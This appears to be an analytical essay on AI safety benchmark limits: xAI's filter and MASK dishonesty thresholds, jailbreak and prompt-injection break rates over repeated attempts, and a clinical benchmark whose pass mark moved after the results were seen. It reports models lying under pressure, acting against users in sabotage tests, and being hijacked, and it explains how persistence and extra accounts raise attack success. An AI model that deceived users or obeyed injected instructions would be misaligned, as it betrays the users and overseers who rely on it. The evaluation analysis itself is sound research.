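xAI developed the first test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test mixes harmless and restricted queries and is not public. The framework restricts detailed help with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous agents, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and laboratory methods. A filter watches conversations for these topics and replaces the answer with a short refusal. xAI allows exceptions for vetted users and for information that anyone can easily find online.

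The limit doesn't count refusals of harmless queries, and it doesn't cover hacking or nuclear weapons. xAI planned to add limits based on other benchmarks but added none in its December 2025 version.

The framework also leaves out the attack conditions, which make a large difference. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the filter missed a restricted query, both when the user asked directly and when the prompt contained an injection, which slips in extra instructions to get past the safeguards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) report refusals instead (SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI). The table converts these into the share of dangerous queries that got through, and compares it with the limit of 5% and with half that limit:

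| System and test | Biology | Chemistry | Below 5% | Below 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1's filter, direct queries | 3% | 0% | both | chemistry only |
| Grok 4.1's filter, prompt injection | 20% | 12% | neither | neither |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.1% | 3.3% | both | biology only |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | both | both |

Grok 4.1 may have done better than its filter alone, because the model can still refuse a query that the filter misses. With prompt injection, the whole system would have met the 5% limit on biology only if the model had refused more than three quarters of the missed queries. xAI doesn't report how many the model refused.

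None of the three cards gives the number of queries. Even if a model answers no harmful queries, the test needs about 60 of them to support a claim of "below 5%", by the rule of three. Someone who can keep rephrasing a request also has a better chance of getting an answer than the single-query rate suggests.

Before Grok 4.1, xAI gave no figures for the restricted queries in its cards. It reported answer rates of 0% to 1% on a broader set of harmful requests, such as help with fraud, terrorism or hacking. xAI later discovered that it had mistakenly tested only the English requests. When tested in all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned before replying and 5% when it did not. Neither figure would meet a limit of "below 5%" if xAI applied one to this set.

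### How MASK separates a lie from a mistake

A model that gives a false answer may be lying or may simply not know better. MASK has 1,000 questions, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes three steps for telling the two apart:

1. put the model in a situation where lying is advantageous, and record its answer;
2. ask about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes;
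3. compare the two.

Suppose a model playing a bank's spokesperson tells a customer that the bank has never paid a fine. The statement is a lie if the model consistently answers in neutral settings that the bank did pay one. If it consistently answers that there was no fine, the statement is a mistake, which MASK doesn't count as dishonest.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. An evasive answer contradicts nothing, so it counts in the model's favour. In an invented case, a model lies on 400 of the 1,000 questions, evades 300 and does neither on the rest:

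| Treatment of evasive answers | Dishonesty rate | Limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| count them as not lying (xAI's method) | 400/1,000 = 40% | pass |
| leave them out | 400/700 = 57% | fail |
| count them as dishonest | 700/1,000 = 70% | fail |

Under xAI's method, a model that evaded every question would have a dishonesty rate of zero. Separating evasion from lying is reasonable, since a spokesperson who declines to comment deceives nobody, but it means the rate partly measures how willing a model is to answer at all. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) suggests that the model's dishonesty rate is high partly because xAI trained it to answer every query that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

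### The Grok models against the 50% limit

These are the MASK results that xAI published while the limit was in its framework:

| Model | Card | Dishonesty rate | Limit of 50% | Limit of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | pass | fail |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | fail | fail |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | pass | fail |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | fail | fail |
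| Grok 4.1, reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | pass | fail |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | pass | fail |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | pass | fail |

If the limit had been half as high, every model would have failed, although Grok 4.20 would have come within two percentage points of passing. With a limit of 45%, both versions of Grok 4.1 would have failed, but Grok 4 would have passed.

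The dishonesty rate rose towards the 50% limit from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1, even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and found that this training reduced lying. With reasoning, Grok 4.1 stayed under the limit by about 10 questions out of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 46% to 52%, so the result doesn't show that the true rate was below the limit.

The rate fell to 27% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI thinks the model may have become more honest because it follows instructions better. But xAI used a modified version of MASK, didn't describe the changes, and compared the result with the same 43% it had reported for Grok 4 in 2025, so some of the improvement may come from the changes to the test. xAI has no MASK result for the version of Grok 4.20 that runs as a team of cooperating agents, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions.

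Two models exceeded the limit and xAI released them anyway. Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it by almost 22 points, according to its model card, which is dated six days after the framework. xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. Yet xAI also wrote in the card that it ran its usual safety tests because people could use the model for general chat. The framework has no exemption for coding models. It does allow the benefits of a release to outweigh a benchmark result, but xAI doesn't cite that clause or mention the limit in the card.

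The other case is Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the limit either, but advises developers who need truthful answers to switch reasoning on and add an instruction to be honest.

### The case for published limits

A published limit lets outsiders compare a developer's results with its promises. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 blog post, made this comparison soon after the framework appeared. It pointed out that the limit on dishonesty applied to every deployment, and that xAI had not said whether it met the limit on restricted queries. If xAI had promised only an "acceptable" level of honesty, the 71.9% result would not have broken any stated rule.

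MASK is a public benchmark, so other researchers can check xAI's results by running it on a Grok model themselves. The biology and chemistry queries are private, so outsiders have to rely on xAI's figures for that limit. Keeping them private is reasonable, because a public list would help people get around the filter.

Setting a limit before the test also prevents a developer from choosing a number that its model already meets. xAI's first result lacks this safeguard. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the model as already available in July 2025, and its score of 43% appeared on the same day as the limit of 50%, so xAI could have known the score when it chose the limit. The limit came before the results for the later models, and two of those results exceeded it.

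### The case against these limits

Unlike the aviation limit on catastrophic failures, xAI's limits apply to answers in a test, and the framework doesn't estimate how much harm a system at the limit would do. The answer rate also doesn't measure how much each answer would help an attacker.

xAI's numerical limits are only loosely connected to its definition of a catastrophe. Its August 2025 framework focused on events that caused more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) adopted the definition in a new California law, which covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The new definition included smaller disasters, but xAI left both limits unchanged.

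xAI also uses MASK to represent the whole risk of losing control, reasoning that deceptive models are harder to control. The 2025 blog post objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning AI systems that pursue dangerous goals of their own. The objection is strong for cases like the bank's spokesperson, where the model lies because its instructions push it to. Such a model is too obedient, which is the opposite of the problem with a model that escapes control. MASK is still relevant to whether users can trust what a model tells them, but a low dishonesty rate is weak evidence that the model would accept being shut down.

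xAI had no numerical limits for three other risks measured in Grok 4.20. The model's dishonesty rate was well within xAI's limit, but it complied with 30% of malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, compared with 14% for Grok 4. In another test, attackers hijacked it in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4. In xAI's sabotage scenarios, it acted against its user 14% of the time, down from 23% for Grok 4.

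The third objection is that a developer can work towards a known test, and results for Grok 4 Fast suggest this could be easy. An extra instruction to answer truthfully, and to remind users of the truth if they ask for false information, cut the model's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without it. The 21% rate would pass even at half the limit. xAI had not included such an instruction in the deployed model, although its framework says it directly instructs its models not to deceive users.

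An instruction like this may also make a model more honest in ordinary use, in which case a better score would reflect a real improvement. To find out, testers would need situations that the developer had not prepared for. The results for Grok 4.1 suggest that training towards honesty doesn't guarantee a better score.

### From a limit to an overall judgement

xAI (2026) removed both numbers and all mention of MASK in the framework effective from 30 June 2026. The company now reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, adds safety margins and makes an "overall judgment" from all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. The public text doesn't give the values that separate the tiers.

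Grok 4.5, the first new model under this version, launched on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and its model card followed six days later. SpaceXAI describes the model's dishonesty rate as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". The rate was 0.67%, but it was measured with MASK-Rectified, a test that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

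This change is reasonable in principle, because an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But many situations that put pressure on a model also give it a role, as in the bank example, so the verdict depends on what the grader considers obvious. SpaceXAI's cards don't give both scores for any one model, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% came from more honest behaviour and how much from the new grading. The old limit of 50% would mean little on the new scale.

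Grok 4.6 scored 1.90% on the same test, almost three times as high as Grok 4.5. Without a published limit, readers can't tell whether SpaceXAI considers the increase important. The Grok 4.6 card also places the model below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. The card gives the model's scores, such as 67.4% on a test of practical virology, but neither it nor the framework states what score would put the model above those thresholds.

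An overall judgement can include evidence that a single benchmark misses, such as the hijacking results for Grok 4.20. But a developer can make such a judgement without keeping its numbers secret. It could publish its limits, release a model that exceeds one of them, and explain why it made an exception.

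## Jailbreak rates after one attempt and after a hundred

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 applied to a single query, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can try again. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, testers attack a model and report the share of attacks that succeed. That percentage has no clear meaning until they also state how many attempts the attacker had.

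The break rate at *k* attempts is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts draws a violation from the system. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and so

break rate at *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of attempts. After 90 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 60%, although the success rate of each attempt is still 1%.

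### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The best-known figures of this kind come from the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, attacked the model with its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, in which an AI agent uses tools on a user's behalf. Many of the attacks are prompt injections, here meaning instructions hidden in a web page or email that the agent reads. A successful attack might make the agent leak private data or send money.

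Anthropic's system card for the model explains that expert attackers developed the attacks in a public competition, and that Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. The rates therefore describe strong attacks, which few ordinary users would think of. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, copied out the numbers from Anthropic's chart:

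| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

With a limit of 5%, Opus 4.5 passes at one attempt and every model fails at ten.

The news site VentureBeat mistakenly presented the Opus 4.5 figures as coding results, and others may have repeated the error. In Anthropic's separate coding test, which used a different attacker, the break rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

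### Why the formula predicts too many breaks

With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts a break rate of 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The first prediction is close to the measured 33.6%, but the second is far above the measured 63.0%.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose that 63 out of 100 scenarios each have a 7.5% chance of breaking on any attempt, and the other 37 never break. On average, 4.7% of the scenarios would break within one attempt, 34% within ten, and 63% within a hundred. By then nearly all the breakable scenarios would have broken, so further attempts would barely raise the rate.

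A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, shows this pattern in an extreme form. In a test reported in its July 2026 system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard to attack, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of them.

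Similar attempts, such as test prompts written from one template, can also fail together, which makes a series of them less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

### Extrapolating from a few attempts

Testing a model thousands of times in every scenario is expensive, so testers would like to predict the break rate from a small number of attempts. But the rate after one attempt, *p*, only loosely limits what the rate after *k* attempts can be. If a few scenarios always break and the rest never do, the rate stays at *p* no matter how many times the attacker tries. If all scenarios are equally hard, it rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The actual rate can fall anywhere between these two values.

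Even three measured points leave a lot open. The table continues the Opus 4.5 figures under three assumptions:

| Assumption | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios break on 4.7% of attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 63% of scenarios break on 7.5% of attempts, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 62% break on 7.5% of attempts, the rest on 0.03% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 72% | 98% |

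The last two rows fit the published figures equally well. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would break 63% of the scenarios if the hardest ones are impossible to break, or 98% if they are only very hard. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a 0.03% chance of success on each attempt from zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that difficulty varies smoothly, following a standard curve called the beta distribution. If so, once the number of attempts is large, each tenfold increase multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37.0% at a hundred, a factor of 0.56. Another factor of 0.56 would leave 21% unbroken at 1,000 attempts, a break rate of 79%.

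Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the break rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. But the single beta distribution they assumed doesn't fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many never succeeded in 100, so its model had to include a separate group of requests with a success rate of zero.

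More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, 100 times each and without any jailbreak. In their main test, with one answer per request, none of the three judging methods had counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, a language-model judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 50% of the requests. A cruder check, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase, gave 100%, partly because some answers were incoherent. An informal review by hand found harmful answers for about 42%.

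### From 0% to 79% with a stronger attacker

Anthropic's November 2025 card also has a result that looks like complete safety. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking, none of the 200 attempts per scenario succeeded. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the new results. These are the break rates for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both with extended thinking and without extra safeguards:

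| Test | Attempts | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.3% | 17.7% |
| Coding | 200 | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Computer use, first attacker | 1 | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Computer use, first attacker | 200 | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 1 | 28.0% | 41.8% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 200 | 78.6% | 92.9% |

With extended thinking on, the first attacker never broke Opus 4.5 in 200 attempts, but the stronger attacker succeeded in some scenarios with just one. With extended thinking off, the first attacker broke Opus 4.5 in 28.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

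The number of scenarios matters as well as the number of attempts. The computer-use rates at 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which matches the 14 computer-use scenarios in the later card. If an attacker breaks none of 14 scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on the break rate is still about 19%, even if the attacker never changes.

Grading can also change the results. The February card reports ART again after Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected grading errors, and it counts only attacks hidden in outside material. In that version, Opus 4.5's break rate at 100 attempts was 16.5%. With a limit of 20% at 100 attempts, the model would fail on the November figure and pass on the February one.

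### Models that change places

In principle, the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts rises. For example, model X might always break in 10% of scenarios and never in the others, while model Y breaks on 2% of attempts in every scenario. X then has a break rate of 10% at any number of attempts, but Y's rises from 2% at one attempt to 18% at ten and 87% at a hundred. A buyer who expects persistent attackers will therefore choose X, even though Y looks safer to a buyer who considers only single attempts.

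Anthropic's published figures contain several reversals between models tested under the same settings:

| Test | Models | One attempt | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, 100 attempts | Gemini 3 Pro / GPT-5.1 | 12.5% / 12.6% | 92.0% / 87.8% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker, no extended thinking, 200 attempts | Sonnet 4.5 / Opus 4.5 | 19.0% / 35.4% | 92.9% / 85.7% |
| Coding with extra safeguards and thinking, 200 attempts | Sonnet 5 / Opus 5 | 0.09% / 0.18% | 5 of 40 / 4 of 40 scenarios |

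None of these reversals is strong evidence. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were nearly tied at one attempt. Sonnet 4.5 clearly led Opus 4.5 at one attempt but trailed it by only one scenario out of 14 at 200, and the last reversal also depends on a single scenario. It is safer to conclude only that a lead at one attempt can disappear by 200.

Reversals are clearer when researchers compare attacks instead of models. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another after one attempt but more successful by 15 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna. The first had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%, but when both could draw at most five answers, the rates were 16% and 66%. The change also restricted how the first attack searched for a prompt, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

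### Break rates in late 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART because its models scored too well for the test to distinguish between them. The Opus 5 card uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and at most 15 attempts. Opus 5 had a break rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against it succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. These rates can't be compared with the older ones at 100 attempts.

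Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website, scores 54 models on jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Its headline number is the chance of a break within one attempt. These are the scores of three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

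With a limit of 3%, Astra passes on both, Sol passes only on chemical weapons, and Neon fails on both. But Astra's jailbreak rate of 1.4% after one attempt could correspond to anywhere from 1.4% to 76% after a hundred, depending on how unevenly its weak points are spread.

Gray Swan also runs open competitions, which show how much attackers differ. In the second half of November, 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had the same chance of producing one, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any. Some of the others probably gave up early, but the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, so skill and persistence evidently matter a lot.

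### Matching the number of attempts to the threat

The jailbreak rate after one attempt is the right measure of the risk from a casual user who asks once or twice and gives up, provided that the test uses requests such a person would make. A score against the best attacks from a competition overstates this risk.

A persistent attacker calls for a rate at hundreds of attempts, with an attacker that adapts. Anthropic points out that its own tests are generous to the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may give them away. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the company detects and bans the attacker after a failed attempt with probability *d*. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

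*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the user banned, an attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. An attacker with ten accounts has a 62% chance, and one who is never banned will eventually succeed. The right number of attempts to test therefore depends on how easily a banned user can return.

Extra attempts may add little if the attacker is skilled. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a method that refines its attack step by step succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. Money may then be a better unit than attempts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while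 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

Across millions of users, the expected number of successful jailbreaks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average single-attempt success rate. A million attempts at 0.2% produce about 2,000 jailbreaks, whether the weak points are spread evenly or concentrated in a few scenarios. The single-attempt rate is therefore enough for minor harms that add up, such as insults. Prompt injection is less predictable because many agents can read the same poisoned web page, and if they all run the same model, nearly all of them may resist it or nearly all may obey.

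For a harm so severe that one success is too many, the relevant *k* is the total number of attempts by all attackers. Attackers also share what works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates yearly risk based on the number of attempts, the time people spend on each, the damage per success and when someone releases a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a method that works for almost any request. Once it is released, attackers in the simulation make progress as if the safeguards were gone, so a low break rate measured earlier no longer describes the risk.

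The break rate also counts all jailbreaks equally. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Under this scheme, a jailbreak that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could rank above one that succeeds every time but reveals only information found in library books.

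## A clinical benchmark that raised its pass mark after seeing results

Daniel Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions about the current rules of Australian medicine for *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) and put them to 28 language models between July and October 2026. He set the pass mark before testing, when it couldn't be fitted to the results, but raised it after seeing them.

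The questions cover subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination and screening, warning signs that need urgent care, and doctors' legal duties. In one, a practice wants to quote patients' reviews on its website. The model has to answer that the law forbids this and that the maximum fine for an individual is $60,000. Of the 28 models, 12 answered this question correctly. A program grades the answers without a judge model, and marks an answer correct only if every part matches the answer key.

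Epstein treats such knowledge as a safety issue because a confident wrong answer can cause a patient to miss out on a subsidy or a funded vaccine. He proposes that regulators set a minimum standard for any model used in a clinical product.

His verdict is based on accuracy, which counts "I don't know" as a miss. Different models would pass under a limit on confident errors. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had an accuracy of 61.8% but often declined to answer, so 23.5% of its responses were confident errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right more often (73.7%) but never declined, so the other 26.3% of its responses were confident errors. Under a 25% limit, Kimi would pass and Luna would fail.

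The verdict also assumes that the model must remember the rule. When Epstein included the rule's text in the prompt, every model scored at least 90% on the questions he could compare.

### From 90% to 95%

On 10 July 2026, before testing any model, Epstein wrote a rule for judging the highest-scoring one. It uses the 95% confidence interval around the model's accuracy:

- if the whole interval lies below the pass mark, "models fail";
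- if the whole interval lies above it, "models pass";
- if the interval contains the pass mark, the result is undecided and the test needs more questions.

The pass mark was 90%. The interval for the best of the ten models tested in July was entirely below that, so the first verdict was that models fail.

In September, Epstein added 15 models and fixed 11 questions whose wording had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. On 7 September, already knowing the new results, he raised the pass mark to 95%. He argued that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He calls the new figure his own judgement rather than a standard.

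Epstein has since withdrawn the verdict of failure because a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, now leads the benchmark. The model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%. (Five questions on which the guidelines take no position are scored separately.) Its interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result is undecided under either pass mark. The July models would still fail on the repaired questions, since the interval for the best of them, Claude Fable 5, ends at 87.8%.

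This is how many correct answers out of 137 lead to each verdict:

| Pass mark | Models fail | Undecided | Models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer | 117–130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer | 126–135 | 136 or 137 |

When Epstein raised the pass mark, the leading model had 126 correct answers. It would have failed with ten fewer under the old mark, but with only one fewer under the new mark. Epstein acknowledges that the change made a "models fail" verdict easier to reach. He also discloses that the project would have continued after such a verdict, and that his consultancy could benefit from the benchmark's visibility.

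Raising the pass mark did not produce a verdict. If the rule applied to each model separately, the change would make little difference. At 90%, 25 models would fail and three would be undecided. At 95%, Claude Opus 5.5 would also fail. No model would pass at either mark.

### One wrong answer key

One question is how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever that did not damage the heart. Epstein took his answer, at least ten years, from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had shortened this to five years in 2020. The answer key therefore marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer and eight right for giving the old one.

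Epstein corrected the answer key on 23 October, which raised the leading model's score from 126 to 127 correct answers. Before the correction, one more error in the key, on a question marked correct for that model, would have changed the verdict to "models fail"; now it would take two such errors.

Two more wrong answer keys are quite possible, since Epstein has already found two among the 142 questions and no other clinician has reviewed the rest. Agreement among the models can't replace that review. Most models answered the rheumatic fever question correctly when the key was wrong, but on a billing question eight of nine gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source.

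### What 137 questions can distinguish

The leader's interval includes error rates as different as one rule in eight and one in 25. The benchmark is better at separating strong models from weak ones. Of the 378 pairs of models, 155 have intervals that don't overlap, and a question-by-question comparison separates 154.

Only large differences between the top systems can be distinguished from chance. GPT-6 Astra Pro is clearly ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 79.6%, but its lead of 10.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance.

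Epstein estimates that the test would need about 350 questions for the leading model's whole interval to fall below 95%, if the model kept scoring 92.7%. His estimate was about 205 before he corrected the answer key for the rheumatic fever question, so changing one answer increased the required number of questions by about 70%.

A larger test would also make the verdict depend on the pass mark. If the leader got the same score on 500 questions, its interval would run from about 90.1% to 94.7%, so the verdict would be "models pass" with the original mark and "models fail" with the new one.

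### Choosing the mark after the results

Epstein names three statistical faults in his procedure, the most visible being that he changed the pass mark after seeing the results. A tester who has already seen an interval of 87.1% to 96.0% can announce a pass by setting the mark at 87%, or a failure by setting it at 97%. The interval is equally sound either way, but the verdict depends on where the tester sets the mark.

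The remedy is to publish the decision rule before running the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers commit beforehand to the main measure, the statistical test and the decision rule, including any threshold. They must also disclose which models and prompts they tried during development, because a rule written after a trial run may already fit the results.

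A tester may still find a good reason to change the pass mark. The tester can then report the old results under both marks, as Epstein does, and apply the new mark to fresh questions. His clinical argument for 95% doesn't depend on the scores, and it may well be right. But he has no estimate of the harm done at 90% or 95%, and no doctors have taken the test, so we don't know whether they would pass it either.

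### Judging by the best of 28 scores

The highest of many noisy scores probably overstates that model's true accuracy. Suppose that 28 models each have a true accuracy of exactly 90% and make their mistakes independently. On 137 questions, the luckiest would score about 95%. This effect, called the winner's curse, biases the conclusion toward "models pass" and away from "models fail".

The effect is smaller in AusClinBench, because most of the 28 models are too weak to reach the top by luck. The leader's main rival, GPT-6 Astra, had one fewer correct answer. If the two were equally good and their mistakes independent, the higher score would overstate the model's ability by about 1.3 points on average. That is nearly two questions, and the verdict would change if the leader had two fewer correct answers. The true figure is probably lower, since two models from the same company tend to miss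 the same questions.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the winner's curse by imitating it. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has 500 tasks. Their method repeatedly draws 268 of these at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks all 173 models on each draw. It then records how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks. Small draws are noisier than the full test, so the average excess has to be scaled down:

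correction = √(268/500) × average excess.

The two models tied for first place had scored 79.2%, and the correction was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so the correction was larger than the typical gain from a new record. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

A simpler remedy is to pick the leader on one set of questions and judge it on another, so that luck in the first set doesn't carry over. The tester can also name the model in advance. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) does this to test whether one chosen model is among the best few. This approach is natural for a regulator, because a clinical product contains a particular model, which may not be the top scorer.

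### Adding questions until a verdict appears

Epstein's rule requires more questions when the result is undecided, but sets no maximum. Each additional check of the data adds a chance of a false verdict. If a tester checks five times at equal intervals, with a 5% risk of error each time, the overall risk is about 14%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports a simulation that ranked six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

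This fault has not yet affected AusClinBench, because the number of questions has stayed at 142. Epstein plans to add more in the next release, and the fault will then become a risk.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial before it ends. One solution is to plan a fixed number of looks and use a stricter threshold at each one. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, from a textbook, lists several such schemes. Under Pocock's rule, for example, researchers who plan five looks test at a significance level of 0.0158 each time instead of 0.05. The EQUATOR Network's guidance on reporting trials, *16b. Interim analyses and stopping criteria*, adds that researchers should set these corrections in the trial protocol beforehand.

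Another solution allows a look after every question. Khosravi and Huo describe it as a bet. To test the claim that a model's accuracy is at least 95%, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the model on each question. The gambler's money grows by 50% after a wrong answer and shrinks by 2.6% after a correct one. If the model's accuracy is exactly 95%, the game is fair, since

0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.974 ≈ 1.

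If the accuracy is higher, the gambler tends to lose. Either way, the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A tester can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has $20 and reject the claim with at most a 5% risk of error.

GPT-6 Astra Pro's 10 wrong and 127 correct answers would leave the gambler with about $1.95. At the same accuracy, the gambler would need roughly 600 questions to reach $20, compared with about 350 for a tester who checks the ordinary interval only once. The gambler's method needs more questions because it lets the tester stop at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same principle to build a confidence interval for one model's accuracy that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

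### When a cutoff changes the order

Raising AusClinBench's pass mark can change how many models pass but not how they rank, because the mark is applied after the scores are final. A cutoff applied to each task can also change the ranking, because it helps determine the scores.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, tested how much such a cutoff matters. Their benchmark measures usefulness rather than safety. It has 77 everyday digital tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip, and a judge model scores each part of the result. A task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. They recalculated the results of 19 systems, each a model combined with the software that runs it as an agent, using other cutoffs:

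| Cutoff for a task | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 53.86% | 44.09% | 31.72% | 18.39% | 7.38% |
| Rank correlation with the order at 85% | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |

The rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. If two neighbours among 19 systems trade places, the correlation is 0.998.

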